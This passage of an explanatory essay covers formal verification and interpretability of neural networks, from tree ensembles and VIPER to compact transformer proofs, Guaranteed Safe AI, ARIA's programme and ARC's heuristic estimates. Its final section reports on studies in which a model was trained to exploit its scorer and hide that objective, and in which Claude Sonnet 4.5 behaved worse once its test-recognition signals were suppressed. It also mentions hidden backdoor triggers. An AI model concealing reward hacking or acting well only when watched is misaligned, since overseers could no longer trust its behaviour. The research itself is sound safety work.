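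In an ensemble, an input lands in one leaf of every tree, so a combination of leaves can occur only if all their boxes share a point. If every pair of boxes overlaps, all of them share a point, so the verifier only has to compare pairs. With two features, checking 200 trees of 100 leaves each takes roughly 1.6 billion steps, even though there are 10⁴⁰⁰ combinations of leaves. With hundreds of features, this shortcut no longer helps.

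For those cases, Chen and colleagues calculate bounds. The simplest one takes the worst leaf that each tree could reach near the example and adds up the leaf values. It is sound but loose, because the worst leaves of different trees may require contradictory inputs. The verifier tightens it by merging the trees in small groups and keeping only the combinations whose boxes overlap. The verifier can stop after any round and still give a valid radius.

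The table compares this method with an earlier exact method by Kantchelian and colleagues, which uses mixed-integer programming. All features range from 0 to 1, and the times are averages per example.

| Data | Exact safe radius | Radius proved by bounds | Exact method | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.210 | 0.208 | 0.012 s | 0.001 s |
| Diabetes | 0.049 | 0.042 | 0.061 s | 0.018 s |
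| Spam web pages | 0.00076 | 0.0005 | 47 s | 0.4 s |
| Handwritten digits | 0.011 | 0.011 | 6 min | 5 s |
| Particle physics (HIGGS) | 0.0028 | 0.0022 | 68 min | 1.3 s |

The exact method was so slow on the last two datasets that Chen and colleagues ran it on only 50 examples there, against 500 for everything else.

The proved radii are mostly close to the exact ones, but the exact ones are tiny. For digits, a radius of 0.011 is less than three of the usual 256 brightness steps. Kantchelian and colleagues had found that tree ensembles were the most fragile of the models they tested on digits, which included a neural network and logistic regression. In Chen and colleagues' tests, training against worst-case changes raised the exact radius for digits to 0.264. For an ensemble trained without this method, fast verification may therefore only find a counterexample sooner.

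### Replacing a network with a tree

Neural networks are often easier to train than decision trees, especially as controllers, which have to choose a long series of actions. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, therefore use a network as a teacher. They first train it by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error according to the rewards it receives. Their algorithm, VIPER, then trains a decision tree to imitate the network:

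1. Run a controller many times and record the situations that arise. The first round uses the network, and each later round uses the latest tree.
2. Look up what the network would do in each situation, and add this to the data from earlier rounds.
3. Draw a training sample from the data, choosing a situation more often if the worst possible action there would be more costly.
4. Train a new tree on the sample and return to the first step.

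After a set number of rounds, VIPER keeps the tree that performs best. Running the trees themselves matters because a tree's mistakes can lead to situations the network would never reach, and the tree has to learn to recover from them.

The third step keeps the trees small. In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright. A wrong push does little harm when the pole is upright and still, but ends the run when the pole is about to fall. An older method, DAGGER, counts both mistakes equally, so its trees have extra branches for decisions that hardly matter. VIPER's trees are about ten times smaller, though they could be smaller still without performing worse, according to *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023). *MAVIPER* (2022) adapts VIPER to tasks with several agents.

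Bastani and colleagues tested VIPER on three tasks. Each tree had fewer than 1,000 nodes (questions and leaves together) and matched the network's perfect score.

| Task | Property verified | Main simplification |
|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | local robustness | the tree receives positions and speeds instead of the screen's pixels |
| Toy version of Pong, with a wall in place of the opponent | the paddle never misses the ball | no friction, and a minimum vertical speed for the ball |
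| Cart-pole | stability in a region around the target state | a polynomial in place of the exact equations of motion |

The proof for toy Pong shows why a tree is convenient. The field is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least one unit per step, so it can travel down and back up within 40 steps. It is enough to prove that every ball starting in the upper half returns there in that time, because the same argument then repeats indefinitely. The rules for bouncing and the tree, which has at most 500 leaves, are both piecewise linear. The property can therefore be written as linear inequalities joined by "and" and "or", which a standard solver can check. A ReLU network is also piecewise linear, but it can have vastly more pieces.

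The solver found a starting position from which the tree loses, although the tree had scored perfectly in play. Bastani and colleagues fixed this by making the paddle slightly longer, so the guarantee that the tree never loses applies to a slightly easier game. For Atari Pong, they didn't have the game's equations of motion and could prove only that small changes in the input leave the action unchanged.

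These proofs cover only the trees, not the networks they were trained to imitate. That is enough if engineers install the tree and discard the network. If they keep the network, the proof doesn't guarantee what the system will do, because the network may act differently from the tree in situations that didn't come up in training. Urban and Miné describe the same limit in conventional software, where engineers may verify a simplified model of a system that is too large to check directly, and the result holds only for that model. Extending the guarantee to the network would require proving that it always chooses the same action as the tree, which means verifying the network itself.

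Rudin argued that a perfectly faithful explanation could replace the model it explains. VIPER replaces the model with a decision tree that doesn't have to match it perfectly, only perform well and satisfy the specification. The approach depends on inputs with known meanings, such as the position of a ball. The tree doesn't have to be readable, though. Bastani and colleagues chose trees because their structure makes them easy to verify, and few people could follow one with several hundred questions.

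### How structure shortens a proof

Engineers who have to keep the network can still look for structure inside it. Suppose a network contains 20 copies of the small function g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) − x, each with its own input between −1 and 1:

h = g(x₁) + g(x₂) + … + g(x₂₀).

The specification requires h to stay within 0.1 of zero. It does, since every copy is always zero.

A verifier that bounds each ReLU separately between two lines can show only that each copy lies between −0.5 and 0.5, so its first bound for h is [−10, 10]. Splitting on the sign of x₁ determines the first copy exactly and narrows the bound to [−9.5, 9.5]. After 19 splits, the bound is still too wide at [−0.5, 0.5], so branch and bound has to split on all 20 signs in every branch, which gives 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations.

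Someone who notices that the network consists of 20 separate parts can prove that each part outputs zero, so their sum is zero. This takes two cases per part, or 40 in all. With 100 parts, it takes 200 cases, while the number of sign combinations exceeds 10³⁰. Someone who also knows that the parts are identical needs only two cases, however many parts there are.

The cutting plane that settled g would also work here, applied once to each copy without any splits. Both methods rely on a fact about each part that a verifier treating every ReLU separately would miss. In this example the parts are obvious because each has its own input. In a trained network, most neurons feed into many others, so somebody has to discover which neurons belong together and what they compute.

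The intermediate fact must also be precise enough. If the proof showed only that each copy lies within 0.01 of zero, the bound for the sum would be 0.2, which is too loose for the verifier to confirm the specification.

### Proofs based on how a transformer works

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to shorten proofs about trained networks in this way. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Each model started from different random weights, and on average the models were right on 99.92% of all possible inputs.

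Gross and colleagues prove a minimum accuracy over all 64⁴ = 16,777,216 inputs, which is a broader claim than local robustness. They could not prove that every output is correct, because the models make some mistakes.

They first worked out how one of the models finds the largest number, then confirmed that the others work similarly. A transformer uses a step called attention to set how much each number contributes to the output. In these models, raising a number by one multiplies its attention by about 3.4. If the largest number is 50 and the next is 40, the 50 gets more than 200,000 times as much attention. The model then copies the numbers to the output in proportion to their attention, so the output is nearly always the largest number. The order of the numbers makes almost no difference.

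Gross and colleagues turned this understanding into 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with averages over the 151 models.

| Proof strategy | Accuracy proved | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run the model on every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Also treat all much smaller numbers as one group | 70.2% | 2 million |
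| The same, with a cruder way of adding bounds | 34.9% | 2 million |

The second strategy uses the fact that attention produces a weighted average. For the input (50, 30, 10, 20), it is enough to check simpler inputs such as (50, 30, 30, 20) and (50, 10, 10, 20), which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other. If the model is right on all these simpler inputs, it must be right on the original input. The third strategy relies on the finding that attention depends mainly on a number's size. It groups together all numbers well below the largest and assumes that the input always contains the worst of them.

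The last two rows differ because the sum of two parts' minimums can be lower than the minimum of their sum. Suppose one part of the model contributes y to a score and another contributes 10 − y, where y can be anything from 0 to 10. The total is always 10, but adding the two minimums gives 0, because they occur at different values of y. Interval arithmetic fails on g for the same reason. Gross and colleagues reduce the error by moving the average effect of y from one part to the other before taking the minimums.

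Every strategy combines a general theorem with a calculation on one model's weights. The theorem guarantees that, for any transformer of this design, the calculated figure never exceeds the true accuracy. The researchers' explanation of the model only helped them choose what to calculate. If the explanation doesn't fit a particular model, the guarantee will be weak but still valid.

The second proof needs about four million times less computation than running every input, but it only guarantees that the error rate is at most 4.7%, while the real rate is 0.08%. For inputs of four numbers, running every input is feasible, so the second proof isn't needed. For ten numbers, running every input would take about 170 billion times as long, while the second proof would take only about six times as long.

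Gross and colleagues also measured how much each proof leaves unexplained, by counting the numbers needed to describe the model's behaviour given the proof's assumptions. The proof that runs the model on every input makes no assumptions, so it needs 64 output scores for each of the 16.8 million inputs, or about a billion numbers. The second proof needs about 16,000, and the third about 8,000. Across the strategies, shorter proofs generally left less unexplained.

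A proof can test an explanation, because if the explanation misses part of what the model does, the proof has to assume the worst about that part, which lowers the guaranteed accuracy. Among proofs of equal length that simplified attention to a single pattern, the guarantees were better for models that fit the pattern more closely. But the relationship was loose, and even for the strategy with the clearest trend, closeness of fit accounted for only 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

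### How small errors add up

The attention scores in these models form a 64-by-64 table, with one entry for each pair of a last number and a number it might attend to. A single pattern, in which scores rise steadily with the size of the number attended to, describes almost the whole table and is about 620 times as strong as the next pattern. Replacing the table with this pattern and carefully bounding the remainder gave a guaranteed accuracy of 67.5%, slightly less than the third strategy's 70.2%. A cruder bound on the same remainder reduced the guarantee to 28.4%.

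The model computes the scores in this table by multiplying several smaller tables of weights, and simplifying those before multiplying them would save more work. But each simplification leaves a small error, and the proof has to allow for the errors combining in the worst possible way. The resulting bound was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing.

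For example, suppose a calculation leaves out 10,000 terms, each equal to 0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the terms mostly cancel and their sum is typically about 1. If all the signs agree, the sum is 100. A proof has to allow for a sum of 100 unless it can rule that out. Showing how the terms combine may take as long as calculating them all, and extra layers make the problem worse.

Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors stay small. They suggest that researchers may have to settle for estimates of what typically happens, which would not be proofs. They also couldn't shorten the part of the proof about how the model copies numbers to its output, apparently because they didn't understand that part well enough. Their models had a single layer and lacked some components of ordinary transformers, so errors accumulated even under conditions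 unusually favourable to proof.

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) applied compact proofs to networks that learn a different kind of arithmetic. A group is a set with a certain kind of rule for combining any two members, such as adding hours on a clock face. The networks receive two members and have to output the result. Two earlier accounts of how such networks work, one by Chughtai and colleagues and one by Stander and colleagues, left much of the internal structure unexplained.

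The 2024 paper proposes a fuller explanation and uses it to calculate guaranteed accuracies. For a large fraction of the networks, the bounds strongly support the explanation. The method gave no useful bound for the rest, and many of these did not fit the explanation. A failed proof can therefore reveal that a network works differently from the others, though it may just mean that the bounds were too loose.

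## Verification and interpretability for large language models

A large language model is a transformer trained to continue text. It predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, adds it to the text and repeats. Existing proofs about transformers cover far smaller networks. Gross and colleagues analysed transformers that pick the largest of four numbers. The image transformers in the 2026 verification contest have at most 76,000 parameters, and even the winning verifier left many problems about them unsolved. Casadio and colleagues' proofs about questions to a chatbot cover only a small classifier, not the language model that turned each sentence into numbers.

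### Why faster computers are not enough

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024), who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues that even a model with a few billion parameters is far too large for verifiers to handle usefully. A model with two billion parameters is about 26,000 times as large as the contest's transformers. Faster hardware would help only a little. If every undecided ReLU doubles the number of cases, a computer 1,000 times faster can handle only about ten more undecided ReLUs.

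Attention adds another difficulty because it multiplies quantities that both depend on the input. A ReLU is exactly linear once a verifier knows whether it is on or off, but splitting the ranges of two factors into smaller pieces never makes their product linear. Suppose p and q each lie between 0 and 1. When both are 0.5, the tightest linear bounds allow pq to be anything from 0 to 0.5, although its true value is 0.25. Splitting the range of p in two halves the largest gap between the bounds but doesn't close it. Attention can also carry the effect of one changed word to every later position, so a verifier can treat little of the network as fixed.

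Local robustness doesn't suit text either, because a word can't change by a tiny amount. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ prompts of 20 tokens. A specification could list the allowed replacements, but ten options for each of 20 words still give 10²⁰ prompts. A box around the embeddings would cover all these prompts at once, but most points in the box wouldn't correspond to any text, as in Casadio and colleagues' experiments. The output is also a sequence, and if just two tokens are possible at each step, there are about 10³⁰ answers of 100 tokens.

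Even with unlimited computing power, researchers would still have to decide what to prove. Hatfield-Dodds mentions the property that token probabilities lie between 0 and 1, which is easy to state, but proving it would not show that a model is safe. The rule "never help anyone make a weapon" matters much more, but nobody knows how to write it as a formula over tokens, partly because the same paragraph may be harmless in a chemistry lesson and dangerous elsewhere.

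He also argues that proofs are irrelevant if they treat floating-point numbers as real numbers. This claim seems too strong for the small classifiers that Murray tested, where rounding broke guarantees for untampered networks only at radii far below the usual ones. Those tests don't show whether the same is true of language models, which perform many more operations.

For simple tasks, engineers can replace the network with a program that is easier to verify. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, the physicist Max Tegmark describes an automated method that extracts Python code for addition from a network trained to add numbers. The researchers then use the verification language Dafny to prove that the algorithm adds all numbers correctly. As with VIPER's decision trees, the proof covers the extracted program, not the network. The method also requires a task that a short program can perform, and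 nobody has such a program for open-ended conversation.

### Guaranteed Safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose guarantees about an AI system's effects on the world. They argue that testing can't provide these. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, yet users found ways around its safety precautions within a day of its release. An attacker could also plant a hidden trigger that is cryptographically hard to detect. The proposal has three components:

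- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. Dalrymple and colleagues would ideally have society settle the acceptable risks by collective deliberation.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification according to the world model, and produces evidence that others can audit.

Suppose an AI system controls the heating of a chemical tank that must never exceed 60°C. The system proposes a setting, and the world model gives a range of 35°C to 50°C for the resulting temperature, whatever the weather. The verifier accepts the setting. If the range were 45°C to 65°C, the verifier would reject it, even if the tank would probably have stayed cool enough.

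In this arrangement, which its proponents call a gatekeeper, the verifier can check a proposed action without analysing the billions of weights that produced it. The network's size then matters much less, and most of the difficulty is instead in the world model and the specification.

The strongest guarantee is a proof that the system always meets the specification, but weaker guarantees also count. One is a proved upper limit on the probability of a violation, such as 1%. The weakest is an estimate that approaches a correct limit with more computing time but may be wrong whenever the calculation stops.

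### Modelling the world

Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the physical world. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used a verification tool to rule out failures caused by bugs in the lander's software. Their guarantee didn't cover a defective transistor or the descent itself. An analysis Dickson cites attributes about 20% of the total risk of failure in Mars missions to programming faults, so removing all of them would leave about 80% of the risk.

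One of Dickson's main examples is the threat from synthetic DNA. He argues that the only way to predict precisely what a new virus would do is to simulate its effects on a human body over several years. In 2022, researchers simulated a single, unusually simple cell for 20 minutes, whereas a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A simulation also needs initial data, and mapping one-millionth of a human brain produced 1.4 petabytes. Hatfield-Dodds adds that using a world model just shifts the difficulty to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather researchers examined specific threats directly.

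Nora Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers that a world model has to be sound but not exact. The range for the tank's temperature can be wide, as long as the real temperature falls inside it. Using ranges also removes the need for complete data about starting conditions. Her example of a useful approximation is a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation. The engineers modeled the contact between the ball and the soft rubber with three extra springs, and the robot won matches against human players. But Ammann acknowledges that this approximation has no certified limit on its error. The robot is therefore evidence that crude models can be useful, but not that they can support a guarantee.

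The world model can't be too cautious either. If it allowed for anything, the verifier would reject every action, a problem that also arises when modeling other drivers for an emergency braking system. A model that is both sound and useful seems feasible for a heated tank. In a comment on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, a reader asks how anyone could build one for human psychology, which a persuasive system might exploit. This matters particularly for language models because many of their effects depend on what people do after reading the text.

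Ammann also proposes a monitor that compares events with the model's predictions and switches to a cautious backup if they differ. This would work for a tank that warms up slowly, but the switch would come too late if the system had already published instructions for making a weapon.

Narrower guarantees require less modelling. A reader's comment on Dickson's article accuses him of attacking an unnecessarily ambitious version of the proposal, and cites the suggestion of a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens. If the specification is a list of forbidden sequences, the proof doesn't require simulating a human body. However, it wouldn't cover a dangerous sequence missing from the list.

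### Defining harm, and proving it won't happen

Dickson objects that the most worrying harms are hard to define in a safety specification. A genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it in the wrong context, so a rule against misinformation can't depend only on whether the picture is real. Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harm and causation are hard to formalise, but they point to existing theories of both and suggest using several specifications at once. This would protect against an error in one specification, but not against an omission they all share.

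Critics and proponents also disagree about what the verifier would prove. Dickson writes that most advocates expect proofs of a 0% failure rate. Martinez Suñe replies that a specification can include probabilities of harm, and Dalrymple and colleagues' definition supports him. Dickson's complaint still has some force, because a 1% chance that a synthesiser makes a dangerous pathogen is much less reassuring than a guarantee that it won't.

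He also expects any guarantee to hold only for short periods. Ammann replies that short guarantees can be very useful if a simpler controller is ready to take over. For the heated tank, the verifier would only have to show that the next few actions leave the temperature low enough for an ordinary thermostat to bring it under control. It could then repeat the check before each new action.

Dickson also objects that users can't tell whether a proof is about the system they are using. Someone who talks to a chatbot over the internet might receive a valid proof about a different model. Inspectors could compare the two models, but they would need access to the company's hardware and code.

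### A change of course in Britain

*Safeguarded AI*, from the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), describes a programme based on these ideas, on which the agency is spending £59 million. The original plan, from early 2024, was to show that AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees. ARIA also hoped to build a consensus that companies should deploy powerful AI only through gatekeepers.

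In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), David Dalrymple, then the programme's director, explains why he stopped a competition to fund a specialised machine-learning team shortly before applications closed. General-purpose models had improved faster than he expected, and he thought they would soon acquire many of the abilities the team was supposed to develop. He had also thought it more likely than not that he would select nobody.

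The programme changed further in 2026. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis of May 2026, Ammann reports that £18 million has moved from machine learning to verification tools, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first application. The earlier plan supposed that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, a hypothesis ARIA now considers false. Ammann has replaced Dalrymple, who remains an adviser, as director. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

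It now focuses on verifying what AI systems produce. AI agents would write software together with proofs, and a small trusted program would check the proofs. Dalrymple's leading example in 2025 was a firewall to protect connections between parts of a power grid or water system. An AI agent that is rewarded for passing tests may find tricks that work only on those tests, but a valid proof must cover every case.

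This plan avoids several of Dickson's objections because software, unlike physical surroundings, follows exact rules. He had predicted that AI would help much more with proving theorems than with modelling the world. Hatfield-Dodds also likes the idea of using AI to write verified software, but warns that it can't replace work on the safety of AI itself. For example, a verified firewall may block an AI system's attempt to break into a power station, but it won't prevent the attempt.

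ARIA gives the pace of AI progress and the political outlook as its reasons, so the change isn't evidence that gatekeepers can't work. However, the cancelled projects could have demonstrated a working gatekeeper.

### Estimating instead of proving

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that supported Gross and colleagues' work on compact proofs, concluded from that work that useful proofs about large networks are unrealistic. ARC's main objection, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, is that a proof must allow for every way in which parts of a network might interact, including ways that hardly affect its behaviour. To rule these out, researchers would often have to prove that something has no structure, which is notoriously hard. For example, mathematicians expect each digit to make up a tenth of the decimal expansion of π, but nobody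 has proved it.

ARC proposes to assume that there is no structure unless someone points it out. The result is an estimate, which ARC calls a heuristic explanation, and new information can overturn it. In an example from a later research update, ARC estimates the sum of the sixth digits after the decimal point in the square roots of the whole numbers from 101 to 120. Before anyone calculates a root, the best guess for each digit is 4.5, so the estimated total is 20 × 4.5 = 90. If someone shows that the digit for 101 is 5, the estimate rises to 90.5. If the digit for 102 then turns out to be 4, the estimate returns to 90.

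ARC applied this approach to a transformer that Gross and colleagues had studied, approximating the errors that their proofs had to bound in the worst case. ARC's estimates were much closer to the model's true accuracy than the proved minimums were.

### Counting surprise

ARC measures how much an explanation achieves by counting how surprising the behaviour remains:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation.

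An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so correctly calling one fair coin toss is worth one bit.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates. Its top and bottom halves take the same eight true-or-false inputs, and a final gate combines their results. The circuit looks random, but it returns TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table shows how the total falls as someone notices more patterns.

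| What the explanation includes | Bits for the explanation | Bits still unexplained | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each output is treated as equally likely to be TRUE or FALSE, so 256 TRUEs carry 256 bits of surprise. An OR gate returns FALSE only if both its inputs are FALSE, so it returns TRUE three-quarters of the time on random inputs. Specifying that the final gate is an OR and not an AND takes one bit and reduces the surprise of the outputs to 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 106.25 bits.

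The next pattern concerns 15 pairs of matching connections in the two halves. In the first layer, exactly one connection in each pair has a NOT gate. In the later layers, either both have one or neither does. The two halves therefore tend to give different outputs, which raises the chance of TRUE from 75% to 78.125%. But specifying the pattern takes 15 bits, so the total number of bits barely changes.

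Finally, wherever the top half has an AND gate, the bottom half has an OR gate, and vice versa. There are seven such pairs, which add seven bits. Together with the NOT gates, they make the bottom half return the opposite of the top half. One of the halves therefore always returns TRUE, so the output is always TRUE. This last explanation is a proof. The one in the second row isn't, because many circuits that end in an OR gate sometimes return FALSE.

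ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random and making the bottom half its negation. Choosing the gates by coin toss would produce all 23 matches about once in 8.4 million attempts. The explanation therefore takes as many bits to state as the design contributed, and there is no reason to expect a better one.

### Surprising compared with what?

These totals depend on a reference class, the set of alternatives that count as equally likely. If we knew that circuits of this kind return TRUE 90% of the time, the behaviour would start at 39 bits instead of 256. If all of them ended in an OR gate, noticing the OR would add no bits. The calculation also adds no bits for the choice to compare the top half with the bottom half, although someone might have tried many other comparisons first.

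Choosing a baseline is harder for a trained network. We could compare it with networks that have random weights or with other networks trained on the same data, and a behaviour that is very surprising in the first group may be routine in the second. It is also unsettled whether an explanation should be penalised for its length or for the computation needed to use it. ARC suggests comparing the surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour, which is easy to count for a circuit built from coin tosses but much harder for a network trained for months.

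ARC also hasn't settled which rules a good estimator should follow. One principle is that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors, since it could then correct them. ARC tried to turn this into a precise requirement, but rejected that version after running into obstacles even on simple problems.

### A contest with random sampling

ARC's *Competing with sampling* (Eric Neyman, 2025) sets a more concrete target, to beat random sampling at estimating how often a model behaves in a given way. This matters most for rare catastrophes. Suppose a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each of which holds for one input in a million. Its probability is then 10⁻¹⁸. Estimating that by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs, whereas estimating the three conditions separately would take about three million.

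The calculation is correct only if the three conditions are independent. If one hidden cause always produced all three together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times higher than the estimate. A valid proof could not understate the risk in this way, because it would have to rule out the hidden cause.

ARC conjectures that every network has a reasonably short explanation from which an estimator can deduce the network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in a similar amount of time. It calls this the "matching sampling principle". For a yes/no output that is evenly split, 10,000 samples give a typical error of half a percentage point, so an estimator that takes a similar amount of time must have an error no larger than that. ARC expects to do much better than sampling on trained networks, because training gives them structure.

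The results so far concern much simpler objects:

- For regions that random flat boundaries cut out of a high-dimensional space, ARC reported an algorithm that matches sampling in theory and in practice.
- For networks with random weights, it had successful experiments and a sketch of a proof.
- For trained networks, it had made partial progress on those with one very wide hidden layer, when training adjusts only the second layer of weights.

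In 2026, ARC's Jacob Hilton described more general methods for the first kind of problem, according to PulseAugur's *New methods estimate expectations of random products*. A summary of the talk *Low probability estimation* reports that in ARC's earlier work on trained models, methods that look inside a model beat naive sampling, and that the team then moved to simpler networks with random weights. This work is still far from language models, and ARC's returning executive director calls the agenda an ambitious bet in *Returning to ARC*.

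ARC's explanations differ from both proofs and ordinary interpretability. They may be as large as the network and just as incomprehensible to people, because only an algorithm has to read them. That algorithm doesn't have to check that an explanation is true, whereas a small checker will catch any mistake in a proof, however unreliable the search that produced it. ARC instead uses a second program to build the explanation while the network trains, and hopes to show that the resulting estimates are accurate on average. That program may take as long as the training itself, which would roughly double the cost of a model.

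David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* questions whether anyone could find such explanations. A supporter replies that similar doubts could have been raised about ordinary training, which has to balance memorising facts against compressing them into a general rule, yet training works. The analogy gives some reason for hope, but training has a clear score to improve, while the score for explanations is unsettled because it depends on the choice of reference class. *ARC's research agenda*, an outside assessment by a mathematician who discloses having been turned down for a research placement at ARC, praises some of the mathematics but finds its connection to safety less clear.

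### Looking inside models before release

AI companies mostly want explanations that people can understand. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, argued in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that developers can't reliably detect deception from a model's answers, because a deceptive model would give reassuring ones. He also noted that the opacity of these models rules out some uses, such as mortgage decisions, where the law requires reasons. He compared the tool he wanted to a brain scan, and set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in models by 2027.

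Researchers hoped that one tool, the sparse autoencoder, would make this possible. It is a second network that rewrites a model's internal state as a combination of a few "features" from a very long list. Ideally, each feature has a meaning people can recognise, such as a programming error or flattery. Researchers can then turn a feature up or down and see how the model's behaviour changes.

Anthropic tested interpretability tools in a 2025 experiment, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. One group trained a model to exploit flaws in the system that scored its answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four other teams investigated the model without being told about the training. Three found the hidden objective, using sparse autoencoders, searches of the training data and ordinary questioning. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not. The experiment shows that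 access to a model's weights and data can help. But because the data searches and questioning also contributed, the result doesn't measure what interpretability adds by itself.

Anthropic has also used internal analysis to audit models before release. During tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025, the model sometimes remarked that it seemed to be in a test, so its good behaviour might have depended on recognising the situation. Researchers suppressed internal signals linked to that recognition, and in some cases the model then behaved worse. Reading its answers alone would not have revealed this. However, suppressing a signal can disturb other parts of the model, so the worse behaviour may not be exactly what users would have seen.

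Other results have been disappointing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that classifiers built on sparse autoencoder features were worse at detecting harmful requests from a language model's internal state than a linear probe, a much simpler classifier trained directly on that state. They did especially badly on kinds of request that were missing from the training data. A probe can be good at detecting such requests, but it doesn't explain how the model arrives at its answer. Because of these results, the team gave sparse autoencoders a lower priority. Later that year it announced a broader move from trying to reverse-engineer whole models to methods that demonstrably help with practical tasks.

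Unlike proofs, even the successful audits cover only the conversations that researchers tried and the features they found. Generalizing further calls for caution, because most of the circuits that Hadad and colleagues sampled failed on inputs close to the tested ones, and a language model has vastly more parts and inputs than those small networks. An audit that finds a problem is therefore more conclusive than one that doesn't. If a model misbehaves when researchers suppress a signal, they have found a problem to investigate, but if nothing changes, they may have suppressed the wrong signal.
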